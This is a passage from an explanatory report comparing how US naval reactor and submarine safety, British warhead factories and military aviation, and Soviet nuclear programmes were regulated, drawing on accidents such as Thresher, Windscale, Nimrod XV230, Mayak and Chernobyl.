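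Outsiders have checked parts of the record, mostly long ago. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, judged the dose records at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard to be complete. GAO spent 14 months on the programme's Energy Department sites and found in 1991 that exposures were lower than at commercial plants and the department's other facilities. The EPA has surveyed harbours for radioactivity and agreed with the Navy's results, but its latest reports are from 2005, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026). More recently, university researchers have studied cancer deaths among submariners and shipyard workers. All but one of the studies in which the Navy took part found no discernible link with radiation from its reactors, and the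 other found that leukaemia risk rose slightly with dose.

### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test 200 miles off the coast of Maine, killing all 129 people on board. The wreck lies in 8,500 feet of water. Scientists have found traces of radioactivity from its cooling system in the sediment but no sign of a release from the fuel, so the loss does not appear in the programme's record as a reactor accident.

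A Navy court of inquiry thought a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room. Spray may then have damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. When the crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, ice probably blocked the air lines. Bruce Rule, a Navy acoustics analyst, later argued from underwater recordings that an electrical fault had stopped the reactor before any flooding.

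On either account, the reactor's shutdown contributed to the loss of the ship. An automatic shutdown is usually the safe response to a fault at a power station, but it can be fatal on a submarine at great depth, which needs its engines to drive it to the surface. Naval Reactors afterwards changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. An agency that measured only reactor accidents might have seen no reason to make that change.

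The shipyard also had a warning before the voyage, when workers used ultrasound to test 145 of the roughly 3,000 brazed joints in the ship's pipes and found that about 14 per cent fell below the standard. The ship sailed with most of the other joints untested.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification scheme for the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, runs the scheme separately from Naval Reactors. Each part needs "objective quality evidence", such as test results or measurements that someone else can verify. Three groups share the decisions: a programme manager responsible for cost and schedule, engineers who control the technical requirements, and a safety office that audits compliance. The manager cannot waive a requirement alone. In practice the safety office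 is an independent internal regulator, although all three groups answer to the same command.

| Power | Reactors | Submarine hulls and flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The director of Naval Reactors | Naval Sea Systems Command, by withholding certification |
| Inspect | The director's staff, and environmental agencies at land sites | The command's safety auditors |
| Publish | Naval Reactors | The Navy |
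| Punish | The Navy and the Energy Department; prosecutors for crimes | The Navy; prosecutors for crimes |

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968 with 99 men. It lacked SUBSAFE certification because the Navy had postponed some of the required work. Investigators never established why it sank, so nobody knows whether that work would have saved it.

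The Navy can therefore say that it has never lost a certified submarine. But comparing losses before and after SUBSAFE exaggerates its effect, because the earlier period includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s. The Navy lost three submarines between 1946 and 1963. Besides the Thresher, one sank after a battery fire and another after a collision, accidents that SUBSAFE was not designed to prevent. The scheme probably helped, but better ships and fewer accidents of other kinds also contributed.

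### Thirty years of false test results

SUBSAFE depends on truthful evidence. In June 2020 the Justice Department disclosed that a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, had supplied the Navy with substandard steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy required tests of the steel's strength and toughness (its resistance to breaking under a sudden blow, such as a collision). From about 1985 to 2017, the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, changed failing results to passing ones. Prosecutors counted more than 240 batches with falsified results, about half of the steel the foundry cast for the Navy.

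The shipyards accepted the certificates, and for some 32 years neither they nor the Navy's auditors discovered the fraud. A laboratory employee at the foundry noticed altered records in 2017. The foundry's owner, Bradken, told the Navy about discrepancies, but prosecutors said the company misleadingly suggested that fraud had not caused them. Bradken paid $10.9 million in a settlement. Thomas pleaded guilty in 2021 and was sentenced to two and a half years in prison and fined $50,000.

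No hull is known to have failed because of the castings, although the Navy had to assess the affected submarines and monitor them more closely. Naval Reactors isn't responsible for hulls, so the case isn't direct evidence about the reactor programme. But the hull and reactor programmes both rely on suppliers' test records, and an auditor who checks only whether the paperwork is complete will miss invented results. An external regulator could have made the same mistake. Independent tests on a random sample of castings would have had a good chance of exposing the invented results, whoever ordered the tests.

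### What the Columbia investigators admired

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 compared NASA with Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. It found that the Navy's programmes kept control of technical requirements away from managers under schedule and cost pressure, while NASA's shuttle managers could influence the safety staff who were supposed to challenge them. It also praised Naval Reactors for seeking out minority opinions and studying other organisations' failures. Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of the earlier *Challenger* disaster to more than 5,000 of its staff.

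Neither of these Navy programmes had an outside regulator, so the comparison supports a careful form of self-regulation. But the board chose organisations already known for their safety, which makes it hard to tell which of their habits mattered, because less successful agencies may also have had strict procedures and welcomed dissent. The shuttle was also an experimental vehicle that flew a few times a year, whereas the Navy operates dozens of similar reactors every day.

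### Other explanations

The Navy's technology may explain part of its record. Rickover tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal on the USS *Seawolf* in 1957, then settled on pressurised water for every later ship. The designs are small and fairly simple, and engineers have had seven decades to correct them, while the work at the weapons plants was far more varied. But keeping to one technology was also a management decision, which an agency rewarded for novelty might not have made.

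Funding has also been steady. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for Naval Reactors in fiscal 2026, and Houston thanked senators for their "historically strong support". Even so, Houston reported about $7 billion in environmental liabilities and said that many key buildings date from the late 1940s.

Rickover's personal influence is harder to separate from the organisation he built. The record has lasted more than 40 years since he left, so it did not depend on his presence, but his successors inherited his rules and the people he trained. Concentrating so much authority in one person was also risky. In 1985 the Navy Secretary censured Rickover for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which builds submarines for the Navy.

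Crews and foreign governments also put pressure on the programme. Crews sleep a short distance from the reactor and rely on it for air and water. American nuclear ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and any of those governments could turn them away after an accident. The managers of a remote weapons plant had less to lose from contaminating the ground, especially while the contamination was secret.

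Limited public data complicates any explanation. The programme did not issue its handbook between 2021 and 2024, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025), although the yearly radiation reports continued. A large release of radioactivity would be hard to hide from the states and foreign ports that monitor their own harbours. Cooling failures that crews corrected at sea would be much easier to keep secret, and those are the events an outside regulator would most want to study.

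## British nuclear sites and military aircraft

Britain allows more outside regulation than the United States, where no outside safety regulator can give orders to the Navy's reactor programme or the nuclear weapons plants. A civilian agency, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), licenses the two factories that make Britain's nuclear warheads. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) regulates military aircraft itself, but since 2010 it has kept the regulator separate from the people who buy and fly them.

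A fire in a plutonium reactor at Windscale in 1957 hastened the licensing of nuclear sites, although the warhead factories were not licensed for another 40 years. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 led to the creation of a regulator for military aviation.

### The Windscale fire

Britain built two reactors, known as piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Pile No. 1 started up in October 1950 and Pile No. 2 the following June. Each was a huge block of graphite with channels through it for the uranium fuel. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, then out through a tall chimney.

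From 1954 the piles belonged to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a state corporation that ran the bomb programme as well as most civilian nuclear research. The Authority had its own safety staff, and its operators did not need approval from anyone outside it.

The graphite was itself a hazard, because neutrons from the chain reaction knocked its carbon atoms out of position and the displaced atoms stored energy that could later escape as a burst of heat. The operators warmed the graphite from time to time so that the atoms slipped back into place and released this energy gradually.

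The operators began one of these releases in Pile No. 1 on 7 October 1957. The next morning they judged from their instruments that the graphite was cooling too early, so they heated it again. But the thermometers were placed for normal running and missed the hottest parts of the core. Metal in at least one channel overheated and caught fire. On 10 October radiation readings rose in the chimney, and the air the operators blew in to cool the pile fed the fire.

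Workers who looked into the core saw fuel glowing red. They pushed fuel out of the surrounding channels to make a firebreak and tried carbon dioxide, which did not put the fire out. On the morning of 11 October they pumped in water, knowing it might cause an explosion. The fire died down after Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, had the cooling air shut off.

Filters at the top of the chimney, which the builders had added late and at great expense, caught part of the radioactive material. Enough iodine still escaped that the authorities banned milk from farms across about 200 square miles. One estimate puts the long-term toll at about 100 deaths from cancer, though studies of the population suggest that the true number was lower.

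Sir William Penney, who led the Authority's own work on weapons, chaired the first inquiry. He finished within three weeks of the fire and criticised the second heating, the instruments and the way the Authority organised the work. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, hoped to revive nuclear cooperation with the United States and did not want the Americans to read all of these criticisms. He published a shorter account that put more weight on staff mistakes, and the full report stayed secret until 1988. Penney seems to have been frank, but how much the public learned depended on a government that had reasons to hide his findings. Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrialist from outside the Authority, then reviewed its organisation and safety arrangements.

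The Authority never restarted either pile. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA’s first 50 years*, officials had already proposed an independent inspectorate, and the fire brought it about sooner.

### How licensing reached the state

The *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959* required operators of nuclear installations to hold a site licence, and the government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate to check them. The Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, so it did not apply to the Authority's Windscale site.

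The case for the exemption was that a 1954 law already required the Authority to prevent radiation from its sites from hurting anyone, much of its work was secret, and it employed most of the country's reactor experts. A new inspectorate could hardly have matched that expertise. But the Authority already had both the duty and the experts when its Windscale reactor caught fire in October 1957.

On the civilian side, the inspectorate soon showed what a licence could do. In the early 1970s it stopped the construction of two reactors at Hartlepool because an inspector was unhappy with the design of the boilers. The changes took nearly 18 months and cost the national electricity utility a great deal of money. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts this episode and traces how licensing spread to work that had been exempt:

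- In the early 1970s it reached the production and reprocessing of nuclear fuel, when the Authority's plants passed to a new company, British Nuclear Fuels.
- In 1987 it reached the refuelling of nuclear submarines, when the government contracted out the naval dockyards.
- In the 1990s the government ended the exemption for the Authority's remaining sites, and in 1997 the exemption for the weapons factories.

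Three of these steps involved work that had passed, or was passing, from the state to a company. ONR's 2015 *General Agreement between Ministry of Defence and Office for Nuclear Regulation* sets out the legal rule behind this pattern. The licensing law does not apply where the MOD directly controls nuclear work, because the MOD is part of the Crown, the legal name for the British state. It does apply where a company controls the work under contract, even if the MOD owns the buildings and equipment. Under Section 110 in the United States, by contrast, a government contract can remove the need for a licence.

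### The licence at Aldermaston

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) makes warhead components at Aldermaston in Berkshire and assembles warheads at nearby Burghfield. A private consortium, Hunting-BRAE, was running both sites when the licence took effect on 1 July 1997. Lord Gilbert, a defence minister, told Parliament that the licence would put them under "the same regulatory regime as civil nuclear sites" (Hansard, 1997).

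Contractors at Aldermaston had already found that land was contaminated and that the public did not believe the site's statements. John Crofts, an AWE manager, told a conference in 1999 that staff had found it hard to start treating outsiders' opinions as valid. One lesson he drew was that "embarrassment is not a security clearance issue".

ONR took over the inspectorate's work in 2014 as a separate public body. Its *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out the licence's 36 standard conditions, which cover subjects such as training, emergency plans and the control of changes to a plant. One condition requires the operator to shut down any plant or process if ONR directs it to. ONR can also make the operator wait for permission at a chosen stage of a project. ONR (2022), a report on the safety of Aldermaston, describes AWE asking for ONR's agreement before putting a new justification for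 the whole site into effect. The MOD accepts that ONR can issue such directions and permissions to AWE without consulting the ministry.

In 2021 the MOD took AWE back from its private owners and made it an arm's length public body (AWE, 2026). AWE remained a separate company and ONR continued to regulate it. The licence could have ended if the MOD had absorbed AWE's staff into the ministry.

A recent case shows that ONR still uses its powers. In August 2024 workers at Aldermaston damaged an explosive component while assembling a unit for a test, because they had not followed the handling procedure. ONR investigated with help from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator, and concluded that AWE had failed to plan, organise and control the work properly. Newbury Today's *AWE told to improve by nuclear regulator* reported that AWE had until 20 August 2025 to comply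 with an improvement notice, a legal order to fix a breach.

The notice required better planning and supervision in the building where the accident happened. ONR was satisfied with the changes and closed the notice that August, according to its *AWE complies with improvement notice* (2025). The work could not have released radiation, so this was a fairly ordinary case of industrial safety. Even so, a civilian agency investigated an accident with explosives inside a warhead factory, told the public about it and ordered changes. The American safety board could have investigated the accident and told the public, but it could not have ordered changes.

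Because AWE is a company, courts can also fine it. In 2018 a judge fined AWE £1 million after ONR prosecuted it over an electrical accident that nearly injured a worker. AWE's private owners bore that loss. Now that the MOD owns the company and pays for its work, a fine would largely return public money to the Treasury.

### What ONR may not question

The licence conditions do not apply where they would affect the design of a nuclear weapon. This exclusion can cover some of the most dangerous operations at AWE. Under the 1997 understanding between the ministry and the inspectorate, design questions may arise from the moment workers bring explosives close to the plutonium or uranium in a warhead until they separate the two again, and during experiments that combine these materials.

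The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps some influence over weapons work at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). It can inspect the work under general health and safety law and fully investigate any accident on the sites. The Ministry of Defence has promised that AWE will "consider carefully" ONR's comments on nuclear safety, even where they touch on design. In return, ONR has promised not to ask for changes to a weapon or its materials.

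ONR relies on the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR), which is part of the MOD, for assurances about safety evidence that ONR does not see. For example, to show that a building is safe, AWE may need to know how a warhead would react to a fall. The MOD may give AWE the answer without the evidence behind it. If ONR has doubts, DNSR assures it that the evidence exists, and ONR does not ask to see it. ONR's *Regulation of Great Britain’s Defence Nuclear Programme* (2024) tells inspectors not always to accept such assurances without some questioning, but they will still depend on DNSR for the most important facts.

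ONR also shares control over publication with the MOD. It publishes inspection summaries online, and ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026) rates AWE's management of its suppliers "Green" (satisfactory). But the MOD reviews drafts before ONR releases anything about the defence programme, and must justify any cuts under secrecy or disclosure rules. ONR also needs the MOD's agreement to give outsiders the details of an accident.

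### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230 was a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in mid-air from a tanker over southern Afghanistan, and within minutes the crew had a fire warning. They turned towards the airfield at Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded about six minutes after the warning. All 14 people on board died.

The fuel had either overflowed from a tank during refuelling or leaked from a joint in a pipe. It collected in a bay at the base of the right wing, where it touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. The duct's insulation had gaps, and the fuel ignited. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no extinguisher.

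Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined the accident for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the danger to three design decisions over 20 years: the hot duct in the original aircraft, a cooling system fitted from the late 1970s that kept the duct hot for much more of each flight, and the later addition of equipment for refuelling in the air, which made a fuel overflow more likely. Each addition was useful to the RAF, but nobody had properly examined how they would work together.

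The MOD had a chance to find the problem between 2001 and 2005, when it commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that equipment is safe enough for its purpose. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. The MOD's Nimrod project team completed it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave found failures at every stage of the safety case. BAE left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified", without making this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly. The project team then closed the remaining hazards on poor evidence. Many of those involved assumed an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They also missed a warning in 2004, when a hot air duct burst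 on another Nimrod.

He linked this to cost-cutting and reorganisation at the MOD. From 2000 the part of the ministry that maintained equipment had a target to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years. It merged organisations, moved work to contractors and weakened the position of the RAF's senior engineers. The leader of the Nimrod project team was responsible for the budget and schedule as well as airworthiness. One former officer told the review that getting ahead in the 1990s had required mastering airworthiness, but by 2004 it required mastering the budget.

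It is harder to say how far the cuts caused this accident. The design flaws were much older than the cuts, and a well-funded team might also have trusted the aircraft's 30-year flying record. Haddon-Cave's case more convincingly explains why nobody corrected the flaws after the MOD started looking for them.

### A separate regulator for military flying

The MOD set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010, after Haddon-Cave recommended a single, independent authority for airworthiness. The MAA writes the safety rules for military aircraft, audits the units and companies that fly and maintain them, and can withdraw their approval. Named commanders became personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. A project manager can therefore no longer settle a safety question alone to protect a budget.

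In 2015 the defence secretary put the MAA, DNSR and several other regulators into a new Defence Safety Authority, which also investigates accidents. The defence secretary issues the authority's charter, according to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent review for the prime minister (Fingleton, 2025). The authority's director general appoints the head of DNSR and delegates the power to regulate to them (Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, 2021).

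The MAA and DNSR are independent internal regulators, and DNSR's conditions for naval bases are almost identical to ONR's licence conditions. But both regulators ultimately answer to the defence secretary, who also wants the submarines and aircraft in operation. Their independence also depends on having enough staff. The trade union Prospect complained in *Time to stop talking and start acting* that DNSR is under-resourced and that posts had gone unfilled for two years.

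### When the Crown breaks the law

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 binds the MOD as an employer. But according to ONR's guide for inspectors, the ministry, as a Crown body, cannot be prosecuted for breaking the Act, and ONR cannot serve it with the kind of notice that AWE received. ONR can instead issue a Crown notice or a Crown censure, which is a formal finding that there was enough evidence to prosecute.

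A case at Dartmoor prison shows how a censure works. HSE found that the prison service, another Crown body, had exposed staff and prisoners to illegal levels of radon, a radioactive gas, for years. HSE took enforcement action twice in 2023 before deciding to seek a censure. The prison service can respond at a hearing. If HSE confirms the censure, it will be a permanent public record, with no conviction or fine, according to the Cornish Times article *Staff and inmates exposed to illegal radiation levels at Dartmoor jail*.

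The immunity has exceptions. Prosecutors can charge individual officials under the 1974 Act. Courts can also convict the MOD itself under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 if gross management failures cause a death, but that Act excludes military operations and hazardous training. It would therefore not have covered a flight like XV230's, even if it had been in force in 2006.

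| Power | Warhead factories | MOD naval bases and submarine reactors | Military aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | ONR, except over weapon design | DNSR | The MAA |
| Inspect | ONR and DNSR | DNSR, with ONR checking radiation and general safety | The MAA |
| Publish | ONR, after review by the MOD | The MOD, or ONR after the same review | The MOD |
| Punish | Courts can fine AWE | Crown censure, without a fine | Crown censure for the MOD; courts can fine contractors |

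Control over publication delayed disclosure of a problem at Vulcan, a naval reactor test site in northern Scotland that the MOD ran without a licence. In January 2012 staff found low levels of radioactivity in the test reactor's cooling water. Philip Hammond, the defence secretary, did not tell Parliament until March 2014. He said there had been no leak to the environment, which makes the delay less serious for people nearby, although they could not have known that at the time.

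The defence secretary can also exempt defence work from some radiation rules on grounds of national security. The MOD has agreed to tell ONR about any planned exemption and let it comment first, as far as urgent operations allow. ONR cannot block the exemption. The MOD's stated policy is that its own arrangements should then be "at least as good as" the law requires, so far as reasonably practicable.

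### Does a licence weaken the deterrent?

Britain had already licensed its warhead factories when the American safety board argued in 1998 that a full regulator could interfere with national security work. The Royal Navy has kept a submarine armed with nuclear missiles at sea ever since, so a country can have outside regulation of a weapons site and still maintain its nuclear force. This is only one case, though, and the regulation excluded weapon design, the issue on which a regulator and the military were most likely to clash.

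ONR accepts that civilian standards can be wrong for a military reactor. Its guide gives the example of an inspector who insists on several separate cooling systems for a submarine in dock. The extra pipes would make maintenance safer but require more holes in the hull, which would put the crew in more danger if an enemy attacked. A good outside regulator needs to understand such trade-offs, and at present ONR relies on DNSR to explain them.

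Outside regulation also causes delay and expense. Fingleton found that a single defence project may deal with as many as six regulators, and that regulators often demanded expensive precautions out of proportion to the risk. His review also blamed indecisive government departments and an industry with little competition, so it does not show how much of the delay at weapons sites comes from ONR. Although he was asked to find ways to build faster, he did not propose to free AWE from its licence, and he recommended merging DNSR into ONR.

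Accidents can damage defence too. The Windscale fire permanently closed both piles that Britain had built to make plutonium for its bombs. A head of the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator wrote in its *JSP 538* (2014) that managing nuclear safety well "safeguards defence capability". A regulator that shuts a building for a month may prevent an accident that would close it for much longer, although nobody can prove that the accident would have happened.

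The government has accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations and committed to the merger, according to *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026). *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the government aims to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time. But a think tank found that only ten of the recommendations had made significant progress by September 2026, according to Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026).

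The merger may change less than it seems to. Fingleton wants DNSR to become a "defence enclave" within ONR. The enclave would still regulate submarine reactors without interference from civilian regulators, protect secrets under MOD rules, apply the military's legal exemptions and keep its own policies where the defence secretary requires them. Its inspectors would gain colleagues with more technical expertise and, depending on how Parliament drafts the law, a chief outside the ministry. But if the defence secretary can still decide what they enforce, moving them to ONR will not make DNSR an external regulator.

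## Soviet nuclear programmes without an outside check

Eleven days before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The British government published at least a partial account of the fire, but the Soviet government did not admit to the explosion for almost 32 years.

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the Soviet weapons plants. Its institutes also designed the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and for years it employed the inspectors who supervised nuclear safety. Efim Slavsky became its minister two months before a waste tank exploded at the Mayak plant in 1957 and left seven months after Chernobyl.

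### The plant and the river

Workers at the plant, now called Mayak, lived in a closed city, Chelyabinsk-40. According to Brown's *The Kyshtym Explosion*, the authorities checked their political reliability and made them sign oaths of secrecy. In return, they had higher wages, better housing and better health care than other Soviet workers. Anyone who spoke out therefore risked losing these benefits as well as being punished.

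People outside the city had no such benefits. Mayak discharged radioactive waste into the Techa river, most heavily around 1950. About 23,500 people then lived in 41 villages downstream, most of which had fewer than 500 inhabitants, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. Only four settlements on the river in the Chelyabinsk region are still inhabited. The villagers had no say in the discharges and no outside regulator to complain to.

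### The explosion of 1957

Mayak kept its most radioactive liquid waste in metal tanks inside concrete vaults. Each full tank held 70 to 80 tons, mostly nitrate compounds. Radioactive decay heated the waste, so the tanks needed a constant supply of cooling water. According to a scientific account quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), tank 14's temperature control system failed and too little cooling water reached it. The liquid boiled away, leaving dry nitrate salts that grew hotter until they exploded on 29 September 1957.

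*Consequences of the radiation accident at the Mayak production association in 1957* (Akleyev, Krestinina and colleagues, 2017) puts the release at 20 million curies, of which 2 million spread beyond the site. The contaminated strip ran about 300 kilometres to the north-east.

The authorities evacuated the worst affected villages within ten days. By then, residents had received estimated external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligray, according to *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth*. The higher figure is roughly 130 rem, or 26 times the yearly limit that the US Navy later set for its nuclear workers. The authorities took up to 250 days to evacuate some villages 35 to 55 kilometres away, where people received 50 to 270 milligray. In all, about 10,000 people had to leave.

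The authorities moved villages, restricted food and cleaned up farmland to protect people, despite the secrecy. But residents who did not know what had happened could not decide for themselves whether to leave early or stop eating local food, or ask why some villages had to wait months.

Mayak had another accident in April 1967, when wind picked up radioactive sediment from Lake Karachay, which had partly dried out, and spread it over 1,800 square kilometres.

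### What foreign scientists could find out

Vague reports of a catastrophe reached Western newspapers in 1958. The first details came in a 1979 book by the Soviet dissident Zhores Medvedev, according to IChemE, the British institution of chemical engineers. Medvedev argued that an accident with nuclear waste had contaminated a large area.

In the early 1980s Soran and Stillman, two scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, examined his claims in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*. They accepted that a contaminated area existed but were in "complete disagreement" that a waste accident had caused it. They were wrong, although they worked for one of the few organisations with experience of making plutonium weapons. American plants also stored highly radioactive liquid in tanks, so their operators had a practical reason to know how a tank could explode.

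Western governments share some of the blame. Rabl notes in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* that the CIA and other Western intelligence agencies also kept the accident almost completely secret. Soviet sources in a CIA file made public in 1977 spoke of hundreds of deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*. The later Soviet account reported no deaths.

A deputy minister of Medium Machine Building admitted the 1957 explosion in June 1989. According to Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant*, the Soviet news agency Tass mentioned the admission in a short report on a local debate in Chelyabinsk about a proposed nuclear power station. Tass compared the 2 million curies released with 50 million at Chernobyl, but it seems to have counted only what left the site, which made the comparison more reassuring. In July the government sent a detailed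 report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to ATOMICA (1998), a Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia.

### A shutdown that could speed up the reactor

In the RBMK reactors at Chernobyl, inserting the control rods could at first speed up the chain reaction they were meant to slow. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators raised such a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod all the way took 18 seconds. As it came down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

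This mattered little if only a few rods were fully raised, but on 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor had raised almost all of them during a test of the electricity supply. They then pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor's power surged and destroyed it. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by the IAEA's safety advisers, concludes that the rods were probably a decisive factor but may not have started the surge.

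### Who had received a warning

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But in 1976 a commission set up by the ministry after the accident discussed several weaknesses in the design. The Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the RBMK programme, wanted a faster emergency shutdown system. The designers produced one, which worked in 2.5 seconds, only after Chernobyl.

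Operators elsewhere did not learn the real causes of the Leningrad accident, but they did receive a new rule requiring them to shut down the reactor if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, a deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly distributed. He had his own conduct to defend, but INSAG-7 supports him on this point. The operating instructions did not explain that the emergency system might not work with too few rods in the core. The control room did not display the number, and a computer 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

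In May 1983 a KGB officer, Samoylov, described the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl stations as "the most dangerous" and warned of alarming consequences, in a passage that a reader underlined (Samoylov 1983).

Engineers measured the rod effect late in 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute wrote that December that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until that was done, limiting how many rods operators could fully raise.

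According to INSAG-7, the institute that had designed the reactor told all RBMK plants on 2 February 1984 that it intended to set such a limit. Forgotten Chernobyl, a history website, attributes a letter of that date to Ignalina's operators, but agrees that it went to Moscow, the Kurchatov Institute and several plants, including Chernobyl. No limit was set, and many engineers apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposed limit was weak anyway, since a reactor could have met it with only three to five rods' worth of control in the core.

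Less than six weeks after the accident, the authorities announced the main changes that would make the reactors safer. Engineers had proposed many of them years earlier.

### Correcting the blame

At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists attributed the accident to an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators and did not mention the rod effect. The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this account in their first report. As Nuclear Engineering International points out, it also suited Western nuclear companies, which wanted to assure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. Foreign analysts who could not reproduce the power surge in their models looked for another cause, and some suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987.

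INSAG-7 withdrew several accusations against the reactor's staff in 1992. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat. The chief engineer had authorised the staff to disconnect the emergency cooling system, and normal procedures required them to disable an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines. Neither step seems to have caused the accident.

The revised report still faults the operators, who broke the 15-rod rule and changed the test on the spot when the reactor would not reach the planned power. It calls these decisions "most ill judged". But the designers could have foreseen that operators might break a rule without knowing what it protected against, and they had the information to prevent it. In 1987 a Soviet court imprisoned Dyatlov and two of the plant's managers, but none of the designers stood trial.

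### Inspectors without authority

The Soviet Union did have nuclear inspectors. According to Rostechnadzor's *History*, a chronology by today's Russian regulator, the government divided supervision in 1970 among the health ministry, the committee for industrial and mining safety, and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building itself, which gained a special nuclear safety inspectorate in 1972. The government created a separate state committee on 19 July 1983, less than three years before Chernobyl. However, a Soviet commission whose report appears in INSAG-7 says that nuclear safety supervision remained a division of the ministry until 1984.

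The commission's 1991 report to the regulator shows how little this supervision achieved. Designers had to list every departure from the nuclear safety regulations and obtain permission for it. The safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed none, and the nuclear, industrial and public health supervisors all approved it in 1975. The commission found that the design had broken nine articles of the regulations.

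The new state committee could not easily correct this. It belonged to the same group of state authorities that built the power stations and generated electricity. It had no nuclear law to enforce, no power to impose financial sanctions, and too few staff and too little money. It acquired its own scientific centre only in May 1987, according to SEC NRS's *About centre*. The rules also did not require the plant to ask the committee before the test that destroyed the reactor.

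| Power | Mayak in 1957 | Chernobyl in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The weapons ministry | The power ministry and the plant's managers; the state committee had little practical authority |
| Inspect | Specialists inside the nuclear programme | The state committee |
| Publish | The Soviet government | The Soviet government |
| Punish | The Soviet government | State courts, which jailed plant staff |

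The commission's criticisms call for some caution, because a regulator gains from a report that says it needs more power. But INSAG-7, written by outside experts, similarly concluded that an independent review would "surely" have uncovered the design faults. That is true, but Soviet engineers had already uncovered the worst of them, and the country had no body that could keep the reactors shut until their designers corrected the rods.

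### Supervision in Russia

Russia at first made one regulator responsible for both civilian and military nuclear sites, as the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Creates Agency to Oversee Nuclear Facilities* (1992) reported. In 1993 the regulator carried out 5,500 inspections, found 20,000 violations and temporarily closed 78 enterprises, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Agency Reveals Crisis in Nuclear Power Safety* (1994).

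Its successor, Rostechnadzor, supervises civilian nuclear power under a 1995 law on atomic energy. That law excludes nuclear weapons and military reactors, leaving them largely to supervisors within the defence and weapons establishment. The *Russian Federation Government Statute* of 1997 gave the body that developed nuclear weapons a role in supervising their safe operation.

### Was secrecy the cause?

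Secrecy explains why people near Mayak did not know what had contaminated their land and why operators at Chernobyl did not understand the 15-rod rule, but not why the rods were left unchanged. By February 1984 the designers, the Kurchatov Institute and the RBMK plants had all had some warning about the rods. Within the state, the people who wanted them changed could not compel those who would have had to pay for the work or lose electricity while it was done. Outside the state, nobody could take up the matter, because newspapers could not print it, neighbours could not sue and no opposition could question the minister. The government admitted the Mayak explosion only once people in Chelyabinsk could argue publicly about a new nuclear plant.

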